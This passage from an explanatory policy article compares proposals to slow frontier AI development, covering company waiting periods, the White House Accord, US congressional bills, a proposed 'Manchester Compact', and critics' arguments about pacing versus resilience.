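| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government, then other countries | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | With tools that the signatories want developed |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic alone | 14 days from the end of training | Each model that advances the frontier | Evaluators inside the company |
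| Amodei's proposed law | Congress | Risk, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | A much stronger model, or training that the government judges too risky | Evaluators inside companies, and audits |
| OpenAI's limits | The leading laboratories | Perplexity and other measures | Reaching a limit without adequate safeguards | Not stated |

### What governments have offered

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

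The auditors could do part of the verification that a joint slowdown needs. But the deadlines concern how companies manage risk and don't require anyone to stop training a model. Since the Accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline mainly risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

Congress could add penalties. Transformer (2026), a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in when the government could step in:

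- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

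The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the last row of the payoff table, because it combines inspectors with sanctions and could apply before a model goes on sale. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks models can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold in that time. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would come too late to prevent accidents during testing, like the attack on Hugging Face.

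None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh noted in the second part of his account. But sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, and President Trump can veto them. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. He also argues that a company should remain liable for harm it carelessly causes, even if it has followed the rules.

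An American law would bind the companies that are ahead but not their Chinese competitors. Britain hopes to bring in other countries during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China and the United States. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

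The compact would involve more governments than any of the companies' plans. But so far it is a list of principles, with no measure of capability, no event that would trigger a stop, and no inspectors. Disclosure could still help, because governments that learn about one another's accidents have a better idea of what to inspect. The United States and China have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

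### Who benefits from a slower pace?

When Amodei published his first essay, Altman and Musk responded favourably. Governments' reactions were mixed, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition.

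Sacks has a point about audits and resident evaluators, which cost a rich company a much smaller share of its income than a new one. His charge fits the waiting period less well, because that rule would mainly delay whichever company had just built the strongest model while competitors caught up. The charge also doesn't fit well with Amodei's insistence on keeping stricter state laws and liability, which would burden his own company too.

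Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusted Amodei for a different reason. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wanted regulation, but he doubted that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A reasonable test of the company's sincerity is whether it will accept rules and inspectors it did not choose.

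In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) question whether controlling capability deserves so much effort. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

Unlike pacing, resilience doesn't depend on a rival's cooperation. A hospital that secures its computers is safer whether or not any AI company slows down. But resilience takes time to build, and Altman gave this as a reason to slow AI development, so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels". The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to prioritise pacing or resilience, unless AI improves too fast for any ordinary defence to be ready in time.

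Other critics, including MIRI and the signatories of the October 2025 statement, want development to stop. Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but after the second essay he changed this to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop the car.

The comparison is persuasive if nobody can tell where the edge is and one mistake is fatal. Amodei thinks developers can learn where the edge is by studying current models, which a driver in fog can't do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that good safeguards prevent most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, companies that copied those practices would still have inadequate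 precautions, while competition from Anthropic made everyone move faster.

Amodei says that halting AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes that developers can make AI safe, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping would then be the kind of lone pause that Anthropic warns in its policy could make the world less safe. Amodei has not said what evidence would change his mind, and a company whose income depends on continuing will find it hard to judge that evidence impartially.
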